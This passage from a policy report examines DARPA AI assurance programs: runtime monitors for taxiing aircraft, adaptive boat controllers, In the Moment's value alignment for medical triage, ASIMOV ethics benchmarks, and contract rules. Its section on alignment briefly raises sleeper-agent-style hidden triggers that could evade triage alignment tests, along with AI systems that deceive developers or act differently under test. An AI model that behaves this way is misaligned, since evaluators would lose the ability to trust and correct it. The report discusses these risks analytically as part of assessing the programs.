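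A plane that had braked to a stop immediately would have ended up in the same place, so slowing first is no less safe and gives the network two seconds to recover. But the rule depends on a good monitor. If GPS fails and the possible error doubles to 3 meters, the software has to slow a drifting plane when it is only 3 meters off the line.

### The price of a false alarm

Any monitor will sometimes stop a plane that was in no danger. Suppose a plane makes 10,000 trips and the network would steer it off the runway on 100 of them. A lenient monitor catches 95 of the 100 and needlessly stops the plane on 198 of the other 9,900 trips. A strict monitor catches 99 but needlessly stops the plane on 990.

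| | Runway exits | Necessary stops | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient monitor | 5 | 95 | 198 |
| Strict monitor | 1 | 99 | 990 |

Even with the lenient monitor, two-thirds of the stops are unnecessary. The strict monitor prevents four more exits but causes 796 more stops, so it is worth using only if an exit is at least 199 times as bad as a stop. Stops can also be dangerous, since another plane may be about to land on the same runway. Collins listed reducing unnecessary stops as one of its goals. An aircraft maker or an airport is better placed than a university to judge how much worse an exit is than a stop.

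To test the system, Collins deliberately trained networks badly. It trained one only on morning pictures and had it taxi at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon pictures and had it taxi at noon. In the examples Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the plane safe. The slides give no rates for missed failures or false alarms, which a buyer would need to fill in a table like the one above.

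Cofer also points out that the monitors and the backup may be no easier to verify than the network, which would be a problem for the whole approach. Taxiing is a favorable case because GPS gives a separate check on position and the plane can usually stop safely, which it cannot do in flight.

### What the vehicles showed

The first phase ended after 18 months with demonstrations on all three kinds of vehicle. Boeing's small aircraft detected an obstacle and went around it, and stopped when its camera view was noisy or blocked. On the Army's MRZR, HRL's software sorted the points in a laser scan into ground and obstacles. HRL had proved that the software satisfied certain mathematical properties, and DARPA reports a significant improvement over a baseline. Northrop Grumman's undersea vehicle used significantly less time and energy to finish its inspection.

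DARPA's account of the demonstrations gives no figures, such as how many runs there were, how often a vehicle failed or how often a monitor raised a false alarm. The undersea result is mainly about efficiency, so it provides little evidence about safety. The demonstrations do show that the teams could get their methods working on real vehicles, which is harder than in a simulator.

In the second phase, Boeing's problem moved from the ground to the air. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a system from Boeing and the University of Illinois that plans a detour around another aircraft. Its network learned by trial and error in a simplified simulator, over the equivalent of three years of flying. The simulated plane turned and accelerated less sharply than the real one can, so that the real one could follow any route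 the network planned.

In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the system avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98 percent of the time. In most of the failures, the two planes started so close together that a conflict may have been inevitable. The simulations also made the task easier by including only one other aircraft, which never changed course and whose position the system knew perfectly. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the system fails too often to work alone and needs a monitor.

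Boeing demonstrated it in 2021 on a full-size Cessna 208 Caravan at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. The paper leaves the flight data for a later publication, so the success rate it reports comes entirely from simulation.

The program's summary of its results in *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a toolbox for researchers, a planned release through the Pentagon's AI center, workshops, publications and a competition for verifying neural networks. These products are useful, but none of them measures how much safer the vehicles became.

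### What Boeing gave and what it kept

Boeing's most valuable contribution to the universities may have been TaxiNet, a research problem small enough to analyze and realistic enough to fail in interesting ways. Researchers were still using it years later. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) used it to develop a way to calculate the probability that a plane will eventually leave the taxiway or turn too far. SAVER added random noise to the camera pictures and found that the plane could not get back to within 1 meter of the line with 90 percent likelihood. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) modeled the chain of events that leads from faded markings or a faulty controller to a plane running off a wet runway at dusk.

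Boeing also supplied the 1.5-meter requirement. A university can measure a network's accuracy on its own, but it needs a requirement like this to judge whether the network is accurate enough.

Withholding information can matter as much as providing it. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley team which images it had used to train TaxiNet. This was good practice because it kept the testers from knowing where the gaps in the training data were. After the first round of tests, Boeing disclosed the training details, and the Berkeley team trained its own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from that second round.

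The collision-avoidance work was less open. Part of the evaluation ran in Boeing's own high-fidelity simulator, so outsiders can't simply rerun it. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which also studies taxiing, built its own simulated version of the problem. Such substitutes allow research to continue, but a method that works on one may not work on Boeing's plane.

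The owner also influences the choice of problem. A company can offer a problem that its vehicle handles well, or one whose solution it can use. Taxiing seems a defensible choice, since unmanned aircraft do need to taxi, but it is also slow and allows an easy fallback in an emergency.

There is little sign that Boeing suppressed bad news. Two of its employees co-wrote the Berkeley paper, which reports that Boeing's system failed almost half the time. That is evidence of openness, though a company has less to lose from the failures of a prototype than from those of a product, and the public would have no record of a paper that a company blocked. Boeing's work with university researchers also continued. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) had support from Assured Autonomy, and Boeing's Dragos Margineantu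 was again a co-author.

### Boats that adapt to damage

A later DARPA program, Learning Introspective Control (LINC), is a second test of whether pairing a company with a university helps. DARPA (2021) set it up because military vehicles change after they are designed. Crews add equipment and parts break, which may make a control system tuned for the original vehicle unsafe. LINC's controllers are meant to detect such changes and adapt.

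Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing subsidiary, worked with three laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (Mahesh, Paine et al., 2024) describes more than 80 missions on the Charles River in 2023. The vehicle was a small commercial boat whose standard controller MIT researchers had helped design, so Aurora did not contribute a platform that only it could provide.

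The team's adaptive controller compares the boat's movement with a model of how it should move and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. The researchers tested it against the standard controller and a better-designed one that does not adapt. They then disturbed the boat by halving the power of one thruster in software, dropping a bucket behind it on ropes, or raising a sail. The table gives the typical distance from the intended path in meters.

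| Disturbance | Standard controller | Better design, no adaptation | Adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, waves and current only | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Left thruster at half power | 2.54 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Bucket in tow | 1.89 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Sail raised | 1.07 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The paper's headline result is that adaptation cut the error by 45 to 81 percent compared with the standard controller, but most of that improvement came from better design. The adaptive controller was clearly better than the one that doesn't adapt in the bucket test, slightly better in two other tests and slightly worse with the weak thruster. Mahesh and colleagues acknowledge that these differences were much smaller.

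They also sent the boat through a virtual canal 8 meters wide and had it travel alongside another boat, as ships do to transfer supplies. The adaptive controller completed both tasks and the standard one failed both. But they ran only one trial of each controller per task, and they didn't test the better design without adaptation on either task, so it might also have succeeded.

The boat also carried software that estimated the current disturbance and calculated the area the boat could reach next. If that area overlaps an obstacle, a supervisor can see the danger in advance. The forecast depends on recent movement, so it can reflect a weak thruster soon after the fault begins but cannot predict the fault.

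In late 2025, the team repeated the supply task with a 1.5-meter boat and a 5-meter one. According to Aurora Flight Sciences, a person steering alone kept the boat in the safe zone 63 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent when the AI helped the person steer and 94 percent when the AI steered and the person set goals such as speed and position. Recovery from a hazard was 34 percent faster with the AI's help and 61 percent faster with the AI steering, as Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs* reports.

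These improvements are large, but they are relative to manual steering. The 2023 tests suggest that a good non-learning controller might have achieved much of the same gain. Aurora's announcement does not give the number of runs or operators.

For comparison, a LINC team from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA, worked with small tracked robots on test courses built by Sandia National Laboratories. *MAGIC-VFM* (2024) reports that the team's software reduced errors in speed and turning by 19 to 64 percent on four courses. Some of that reduction may come from how the team measured error. It compared the robot's movement with the driver's joystick command when the software was off, but with the software's own plan when it was on, and a cautious plan is easier to follow. On one course, the robot moved about 2.5 times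 more slowly with the software on.

The two teams used different vehicles, courses and measures, so their scores can't show whether working with a company helped. Caltech's experience suggests that a university can test this kind of method without a defense prime if the government provides the vehicle and course. Boeing's taxiing work is a stronger case for pairing a university with a company, because the Berkeley team got an industrial system, a requirement to test it against and access to the people who built it.

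Government-owned hardware is not always open either. DARPA used US Army robots in the Sandia tests as stand-ins for larger vehicles. The Caltech team's robot accepted only speed commands, and the controller that drove its tracks was closed to users, so the team's software had to learn the controller's behavior from data.

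## Firms on programs about machine values: In the Moment and ASIMOV

Two DARPA programs try to test machines on decisions that have no agreed right answer. Experienced medics, for example, disagree about which of two badly wounded people to treat first, so nobody can write a requirement for that choice as exact as the one Boeing could give the Berkeley researchers for how close to the centerline a taxiing plane must stay. In the Moment develops software that can match the priorities of a particular person or group, mainly in medical triage (deciding which patients to treat first). ASIMOV develops benchmarks for the ethical performance of autonomous weapons.

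### Who does what in In the Moment

Developers usually test an AI system against answers that people agree are right. No such answers exist for decisions on which trusted experts disagree, so DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), suggests basing trust on whether the software has the same priorities as a person others already trust. DARPA wanted software that could make these decisions without human supervision. One of its examples is a triage program for soldiers with little medical training. Another program would copy the priorities of the surgeon who runs a combat hospital and is responsible for its decisions.

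DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) names seven performers.

| Task | Performers |
|---|---|
| Identify and measure the attributes that shape people's decisions | BBN; Soar Technology (SoarTech) |
| Build software that can match those attributes | Kitware; Parallax Advanced Research |
| Evaluate both | CACI International |
| Advise on policy, law and ethics | University of Maryland; Institute for Defense Analyses |

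BBN, an RTX subsidiary, is the only one of the seven owned by a large weapons company, though its role has little to do with weapons. Its team interviews medical professionals and first responders about hard trade-offs, then designs experiments to find out which attributes explain their choices, according to Seawaves' *DARPA taps RTX to attune AI decisions to human values*. One of its partners, MacroCognition, previously worked on XAI's psychology team.

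CACI, a government services company, is the evaluator, a role that government and federally funded laboratories had in TrojAI. DARPA barred the evaluator from holding an award for either of the tasks it was evaluating. The separation is less strict in reporting results. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, has co-authors from BBN and Kitware, although McVay, the lead author, heads the CACI evaluation of their work.

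### Turning priorities into numbers

McVay and colleagues measure four attributes:

- merit focus: how much a medic's priorities depend on whether patients are to blame for what happened
- affiliation focus: how much they depend on patients' ties to the medic's own unit
- personal safety: how far medics put their own safety first when in danger
- search or stay: how far they favor looking for more casualties over treating the ones they have found

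An earlier paper, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), uses a different list of attributes. It presents triage scenarios in which each possible answer shows a high or low level of an attribute, such as risk aversion. Most scenarios test one attribute at a time.

The person's answers to a series of these questions produce a profile with a number for each attribute. The software answers the same kind of questions and gets its own profile. An alignment score measures how closely the two profiles match, usually from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match). DARPA left the exact formula to the developers. It wanted the software to match a group of trusted people first and a single person later, which is harder because one person's answers vary less than a group's.

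In Kitware's software, a large language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute and writes out its reasons, according to the company's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A simple calculation, not the model, then picks the option closest to the target profile.

In an invented example with two attributes, a medic answers ten questions about merit and puts the less blameworthy patient first in eight, for a score of 0.8. In ten questions about affiliation, the medic puts someone from the same unit first in two, for a score of 0.2.

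The software then receives a new case. A soldier from the medic's unit started a fight and has the worse wounds, and a bystander from another unit also needs treatment.

| Option | Merit rating | Affiliation rating | Distance from the medic's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the soldier first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 |
| Treat the bystander first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |

The software chooses the bystander. Without the medic's profile, it might have chosen the soldier, who has the worse wounds.

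Suppose that after twenty questions the tuned software has a profile of 0.9 for merit and 0.3 for affiliation, while an untuned version has 0.4 and 0.5. If the alignment score is 1 minus the average difference from the medic's profile, the tuned version scores 0.9 and the untuned version 0.65.

Averages like these can hide serious disagreements. The medic may have treated the more blameworthy patient first in questions 1 and 2 because that patient was about to die. Software that instead did so in questions 9 and 10 would also score 0.8 on merit, but it would disagree with the medic in four of the ten cases, including the two most urgent. DARPA's call requires the software to show the same attributes in the same contexts, which a single average cannot establish.

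A high score also does not mean good medicine. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has more serious injuries than a person who tried to stop the theft. The untuned model treats the thief first. With the target set to high "moral desert", the model treats the other person first, because that person has more "moral merit". Copying a medic's priorities could lead to unlawful decisions, since the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for wounded soldiers.

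### Whether people delegate more

DARPA's main test of In the Moment is whether people would hand decisions to the tuned software. Triage professionals look at records of decisions without knowing who or what made them, then choose which decision-maker they would delegate to. The baseline is software that ignores the attributes. In the first phase, DARPA wanted people to prefer the tuned version 60 percent of the time. For the second phase, the call gives the target as 85 percent in a table and 80 percent in the text.

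The test in DARPA's call compares two algorithms, and a medic who would rather delegate no decisions could still prefer one of them. The targets therefore don't measure the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, although Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the aim as raising that proportion from 60 to 85 percent.

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. The researchers measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions made by aligned, baseline and misaligned software. When participants had to choose between aligned and baseline software, they chose the aligned software 85 percent of the time.

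That meets even the higher target, but the figure in the slides is for "delegators", which may exclude people who were unwilling to delegate at all. The correlation between alignment and trust was also weak, at 0.22 when the software matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so alignment accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust ratings. DARPA's preliminary target for the first phase was 0.3, though on a different measure of correlation. The two results are compatible, because a person can consistently prefer one algorithm to another without trusting either very much.

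The tuning seems to have worked. The aligned software matched its targets significantly better than the baseline on all four attributes and on several combinations of them, and the result held with different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. The multiple-choice attribute tests also predicted what people did in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, such as the order in which they treated patients, but the slides give no effect sizes for the exercise.

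SoarTech and the University of Massachusetts Lowell ran a larger study, in which 263 civilians with no medical training saw a set of AI triage decisions, some of which matched their own choices. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a match raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87 percent (p = .02). Trust was lower among people who got no explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

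Explanations had the most effect when the participant and the AI already agreed. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations reinforce trust but don't create it. This is a warning for assurance, because people who trust an AI system for agreeing with them, and trust it more when it explains itself, are unlikely to catch a mistake they share with it.

People may also be willing to delegate to an AI system without having good reason to. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation depends on the system's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and the actions it can take. In the Moment concentrates on values by choosing cases with no right answer, but a medic in the field will also face many cases that have one.

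The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used In the Moment's methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Participants learned only afterward that they had been judging an AI system. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gives no results. The program's second phase began in April 2025. DARPA had planned for it to cover mass-casualty triage, but Kitware is now extending its software to cybersecurity, where the trade-offs are between keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running.

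### What ASIMOV's contractors build

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) calls for each contractor to produce a benchmark, a generator of simulated scenes and the software to run the tests. The contractors do not build weapons or the software that controls them, and the algorithms tested must already exist and be open to inspection.

Each benchmark starts from the Pentagon's five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The contractors break these into things that software can measure. DARPA encourages them to report the results as "Autonomy Readiness Levels", modeled on the scale engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature a technology is.

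DARPA judges the benchmarks themselves by three measures:

- Coverage is the share of scenarios that the benchmark can score. If it can score 800 out of 1,000, coverage is 80 percent. The target is 80 percent in the first phase and 95 percent in the second.
- Repeatability is the share of nearly identical scenarios that get the same score. If 30 out of 50 do, repeatability is 60 percent. The targets are 68 and 95 percent.
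- Compactness is how far the contractor can shrink the benchmark without losing much coverage. Cutting 100 inputs to 40 gives a compactness of 2.5. DARPA had not set a target when it published the call.

These measures mostly reward consistency. DARPA's definitions refer to correct scores, but its example for repeatability counts scores that match one another, and its example for coverage counts any score the software produces without an error. A benchmark that rated every weapon as fully ready would do well on both. Judging whether the scores make moral sense falls largely to people, including a separate group that advises on ethical, legal and social questions.

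The seven contractors are trying different approaches. Duality, which supplies CoVar's simulator, says CoVar represents scenarios and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. The University of New South Wales is working with Arizona State University on "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", a project led by Deane-Peter Baker, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*.

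DARPA lists Lockheed Martin and the RTX Technology Research Center among the seven ASIMOV performers but doesn't describe their approaches. Like Saab, they are developing tests that might one day be used to rate their own companies' weapons, the same conflict of interest as in SABER. ASIMOV has a better safeguard, because DARPA says the work will be public and that it intends to open the tools to everyone.

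### A drone that ignored bystanders

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a benchmark can find. It credits DARPA without naming ASIMOV, but the team, the five principles and the readiness levels match Kitware's ASIMOV contract. Charles River Analytics is a partner.

The team broke the five principles into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviors and finally 135 "observables". An observable is something a computer can check in a simulation, such as whether a drone detects a certain vehicle. Each has a difficulty of up to 100 that depends on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. If the drone succeeds, its score is the difficulty, with a small adjustment for how well it did. If it fails, it gets no score, and a separate "confidence" figure goes down. The score for a group of observables is the lowest score among those the drone passed.

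Oddly, a failure can raise the score under this rule, as the paper's own example shows. Three observables have difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. In one run the drone passes all three, so its score is 30 with 100 percent confidence. In another run it fails the easiest, and its score is 50 with about 67 percent confidence. A buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the run with the failure. Diller and colleagues chose this method to track successes and failures separately, so the two figures make sense only together.

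The difficulty ratings also need careful interpretation, because a scenario's difficulty for each observable is that of its easiest condition. In the paper's sample table, a low flight at noon in the thickest fog but no rain would rate only 10. This method is cautious when a drone passes, because success in fog doesn't show that it can handle rain, but it can make a hard scenario look easy. The conditions in that table (daylight, rain, fog and altitude) affect how hard it is to see a vehicle, not how hard it is to decide what to do about it. The team also varied the number of civilians and how close they were, which comes nearer to an ethical problem.

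The researchers tested a simulated drone that searches for targets such as a mobile radar, using 215 configurations with 12 levels of difficulty. It recognized civilians, enemies and objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should not have, even in easy scenarios. The researchers conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

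A test of the drone's vision alone would have missed this problem, because the drone could recognize the bystanders. However, the team wrote a simple search program for the test, so the result shows that the benchmark can catch an obvious gap. A more capable system might fail in subtler ways.

The paper describes these experiments as an initial sampling and mentions plans to test other systems. DARPA had announced the seven contracts by December 2024. It planned two one-year phases, the second optional, so a contractor that completed both would finish around the end of 2026. The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the start that DARPA did not know whether the program's goal was possible.

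### Two meanings of alignment

In the Moment treats alignment as a match between the software's choices and the priorities of a chosen person. Alignment-focused groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, are more concerned with whether an advanced AI system does what people intend even when nobody is checking. They worry that a system might deceive its developers, that training might give it goals nobody chose, or that people might lose the ability to correct it. DARPA names no such group as a performer on either program. This difference in subject may explain their absence as much as any barrier to entry does.

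DARPA's *In the Moment* now describes the program as research on aligning "super intelligence". Earlier alignment research, it says, focused mainly on avoiding noxious behavior in low-stakes settings such as chat. That account of earlier research leaves out most of what alignment-focused groups worry about. Despite the new label, the program's evidence still comes from existing language models answering triage questions.

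| Question | In the Moment | ASIMOV |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system follow a chosen person's priorities? | Yes, this is the main measure | Partly, through the commander's intent |
| Does it behave as intended in new situations? | Tested with new triage questions | Tested with simulated variations |
| Can people inspect its reasoning? | Partly, through Kitware's ratings and written reasons | Yes, where the developer gives access |
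| Can people shut it down? | Not among the measures | Included, but simulation cannot test a physical off switch |
| Does it behave differently when it recognizes a test? | Not among the measures | Not among the measures |
| What goals did it learn in training? | Not among the measures | Not among the measures |

The closest overlap with alignment-focused work is ASIMOV's requirement for "test ports", which give evaluators access to a system's intermediate steps as well as its final decision. A drone might spare a bystander because it recognized a civilian or because it happened to be looking elsewhere, and only the first is a reason to trust it next time. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies a similar distinction in everyday dilemmas, using AI advisors that match a person's decision, the reasons behind it, or both. In the Moment's attributes are meant to capture reasons, but the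 researchers infer those attributes from choices.

The programs and the alignment groups hardly overlap on deception. In ASIMOV's call, deception refers to tricks by an enemy, not by the AI system. In the Moment scores the software's answers for alignment without checking whether they are honest. A triage model with a hidden trigger, like the models in *Sleeper Agents*, could get a perfect alignment score in every test that lacked the trigger. Kitware's design would limit the damage somewhat, because people can inspect the model's ratings, but false ratings could still steer the choice.

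The programs also provide little evidence about goals learned in training. Kitware's software receives its target profile as a set of numbers, so a user can change the profile without retraining the model. This flexibility is useful when orders change between missions, but it shows only that the model follows the target when rating a short list of options. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that trusting an AI system with any problem that might arise requires near-perfect alignment and complete trust in its judgment. Results from triage questions can't support delegation that broad.

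The aims conflict over human oversight. DARPA's 2022 call excluded methods that need a person to make or supervise the difficult decisions, although Matt Turek, then the program manager, said in 2023 that some uses would let people override the software. Under In the Moment, a greater willingness to delegate decisions to the software counts as success. A group worried about losing control of AI would welcome that only if the software deserved the trust.

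## Contract rules that decide who can take part

DARPA's contract rules on secrecy, accounting, software rights and conflicts of interest may prevent a university or small nonprofit from leading a team in an AI assurance program. The rules vary widely by program. Universities could lead every part of XAI and GARD that was open to bids, but a SABER lead contractor needs security clearances and DARPA's permission to publish.

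The table compares the terms of the three calls for proposals. The GARD column comes from DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019).

| Rule | XAI (2016) | GARD (2019) | SABER (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | No restrictions expected | No restrictions expected | DARPA must approve |
| Types of award | Contracts, cooperative agreements, other transactions | The same, plus grants | Contracts and other transactions only |
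| Foreign participants | Allowed, within export and security laws | Allowed, within export and security laws | Excluded |
| Clearance for lead contractor | None stated | None stated | Secret |
| Software rights | Government purpose rights or more; open source encouraged | The same; testbed expected to be open source | Restrictions count in the scoring |
| Winning in both technical areas | Possible | Barred | Barred; one bid per lead contractor |
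| Federally funded laboratories | Only if the private sector can't do the work | Only if the private sector can't do the work | Only by exception |

### Fundamental and restricted research

Under US policy, fundamental research is work whose results scientists would ordinarily publish and share. It excludes product development and work whose results the government restricts for national security. DARPA expected bidders to meet XAI's goals with fundamental research and planned no limits on publication. It took the same approach to GARD three years later.

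That decision also affects whether several other rules apply. A GARD performer doing fundamental research did not have to meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity standard for contractors. Export-control law also generally exempts information from fundamental research, so foreign students can work on the research.

DARPA restricts research that is likely to reveal defense-critical manufacturing techniques or how well military systems perform. Its clause for restricted XAI awards barred teams from sharing results with outsiders without written approval from DARPA's Public Release Center. DARPA could refuse, and researchers had to allow four weeks for a decision, so a team with a mid-May conference deadline would have to finish its paper by mid-April.

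GARD needed little secrecy, partly because DARPA excluded attacks on military systems from the program and required teams to use published attacks rather than invent new ones. Under SABER, DARPA pays firms to develop new attacks on military vehicles, so it requires them to get permission before publishing anything about the program.

### How a subcontract can stay open

A university can sometimes publish freely even when the company that pays it cannot. In DARPA's XAI and GARD programs, a lead contractor doing restricted work could propose a subcontract for fundamental research, but had to explain why that work qualified as fundamental. The XAI clause exempted the subcontractor's papers from review, provided the research was unclassified.

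Suppose a defense company is testing a camera for a military drone and pays a university to make image classifiers harder to fool. The university works only with public photographs. It can publish its method without asking DARPA, though the company may require its own review in the subcontract. The company needs approval to publish how well the method worked on the drone. A joint paper with those results would need approval too, so the university might be able to publish the method but not the best evidence that it works.

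A bidder on SABER asked whether university subcontractors could do fundamental research without publication restrictions. DARPA replied that any publication would need review, because SABER is not a fundamental research program. A doctoral student on a SABER team might therefore need DARPA's approval for a thesis chapter.

### Controlled information and cybersecurity certification

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that law or policy requires its holders to protect even though it is not classified. Technical data about military equipment is a common example. Defense contractors that hold CUI must follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The version now in force has 110 requirements on matters such as passwords, encryption and responding to break-ins.

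In SABER, this affected organizations even at the bidding stage. The guide to which parts of the program were secret was CUI, so DARPA released it only to organizations that sent proof of a cybersecurity score or assessment. They had to request the guide by March 31, 2025, 19 days after the call came out. A newcomer with no score would probably have had to write its proposal without it.

The Pentagon checks compliance through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). In the first phase, contractors assess themselves. The second phase would have required many of them to get an outside assessment from November 10, 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it in July. The self-assessments and the duty to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) remain in force (Alspach 2026, *CMMC*). The suspension spares those contractors the cost of an outside assessor, but they must still pay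 to secure their computers.

Government research had suggested that phase 2 of CMMC would drive many businesses out of defense work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments by September, and that over half supported the pause in phase 2. Contractors also complained that officials inconsistently mark documents as CUI, which leaves small organizations unsure what they have to protect.

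EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, has also asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts, according to *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026). The Pentagon's task force on the certification outlined short- and medium-term reforms in late October, according to *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026).

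### Clearances and citizenship

XAI and GARD accepted no classified proposals, and foreign organizations and individuals could take part if they followed export-control and security laws. Those laws can still be a problem for a university, because showing controlled technical data to a foreign student can count as an export even if the student never leaves campus.

SABER's rules are much stricter. DARPA requires a lead contractor to be a US organization with at least three US citizens in key management posts who hold Secret clearances. The contractor must also have enough cleared technical staff and show it can get government approval for a secret computer system within 90 days of the award. The lead researcher should be a cleared US citizen, and everyone who attends the field exercises needs a clearance.

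Permanent residents may do some of the work on SABER, but they can't see classified information or controlled unclassified information (CUI). A university subcontractor can use foreign professors and students only if they are "US persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents, and the university needs a plan to keep them from seeing either kind of information.

A newcomer can get stuck because an organization can't apply for a facility clearance on its own. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. When a bidder asked whether DARPA would sponsor clearance to store secret material, DARPA answered that the lead contractor must be able to store it before the award. Another bidder warned that approval of a new secure facility can take more than six months. Newcomers usually start as subcontractors to a company that already has a clearance.

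### Accounting and overhead

Under a cost-type contract, the government repays a project's actual costs, so it needs to trust the contractor's books. XAI and GARD bidders that wanted such a contract but had no approved accounting system had to fill in a form so that government auditors could check the system they used. An approved system has to track the hours each employee spends on each project and separate project costs from general ones. Large contractors and research universities already do this, but a ten-person nonprofit may not.

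DARPA also offers ways around the problem. One is an "other transaction", an agreement outside most normal procurement rules under which DARPA can pay fixed sums for reaching milestones instead of repaying costs. In GARD, a bidder qualified for this kind of agreement if it was a "nontraditional" defense contractor, worked with one, or paid a third of the cost itself. Most small nonprofits would probably count as nontraditional, so this rule favors newcomers. GARD also offered grants, which avoid the contract accounting check, but XAI and SABER did not.

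Universities face a separate dispute over overhead, the percentage they add to project costs to pay for buildings and administration. In 2025, the Pentagon tried to limit overhead on new university grants and cooperative agreements to 15 percent. Universities sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the limit that October. If the ruling stands, universities can keep charging the rates they have negotiated with the government.

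A 15 percent limit on overhead could leave a university with a large shortfall. Suppose a project costs $625,000 before overhead and the university's overhead rate is 60 percent, applied to all of those costs for simplicity. Overhead is then $375,000, and the award is $1 million. Under the limit, the university would receive $93,750 for overhead and have to find the other $281,250 elsewhere. The limit would probably not have affected SABER, which offers neither grants nor cooperative agreements.

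### Rights in data and software

Performers own the software they write for DARPA and can sell it. In XAI and GARD, DARPA wanted at least "government purpose rights", which let the government use the software and share it with other contractors for government work. Under a standard contract, these rights normally become unlimited after five years.

Bidders must list anything they want to restrict, and DARPA assumes it has unlimited rights to the rest. This suits a university that plans to release its code anyway. It is riskier for a small organization with valuable software and no contracts lawyer, which could give away rights to that software by forgetting to list it.

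A defense prime doesn't have an obvious advantage here. In all three programs, reviewers had to consider whether a bidder's restrictions would make transition harder, so a company that refused to share its software could lose points.

### Keeping builders and evaluators apart

GARD had one technical area for inventing defenses and another for building the testbed. An organization could bid in both, but DARPA barred anyone who won an award for defenses from any part of the testbed. The rule stopped teams from designing tests that favored their own defenses. A university with experts in both areas therefore had to give up one of the jobs if DARPA wanted to fund both of its bids. XAI had no such rule because neither of its technical areas included testing the other's work.

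The GARD rule identified bidders by a government registration code, not by their ultimate owner. SABER's rules are similar, and DARPA told bidders that groups within one company could submit separate proposals if each had its own registration. A defense prime with several registered divisions can therefore bid more than once, while a small nonprofit usually has only one registration.

DARPA also hires firms to help run its programs. These firms cannot do technical research for DARPA at the same time unless they get a waiver. The rule mainly affects government services companies and research contractors.

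Federally funded laboratories face tighter limits in SABER than they did in the earlier programs. DARPA "highly discouraged" them and university-affiliated research centers from bidding and said it would make awards to either only by exception, though both could join the government's own team. The university-affiliated centers, such as the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, include some of the university laboratories best prepared for classified work. Most other university groups would struggle to meet the clearance rules.

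### Which jobs were open

| Job | University or small nonprofit |
|---|---|
| XAI: explainable systems | Could lead |
| XAI: psychology of explanation | Could lead |
| XAI: evaluation | Closed; the government chose the evaluator |
| GARD: theory and defenses | Could lead |
| GARD: testbed | Could lead, if it had no award for defenses |
| GARD: running the official evaluations | Closed; the government chose the evaluator |
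| SABER: attack techniques | Could lead with clearances; otherwise subcontractor only |
| SABER: combined toolkit | Could lead with clearances; otherwise subcontractor only |
| SABER: supplying vehicles | Closed to new bidders |
| SABER: running and measuring the exercises | Closed, except to laboratories on the government team |

An uncleared SABER subcontractor would have a limited role. DARPA expects performers to be able to do "a good amount" of the research in unclassified settings between exercises, but an uncleared researcher could not attend an exercise to see whether the attack worked. A subcontractor can work under only one lead contractor, so it can't reduce the risk by joining several winning teams.

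### What the rules might cost a ten-person nonprofit

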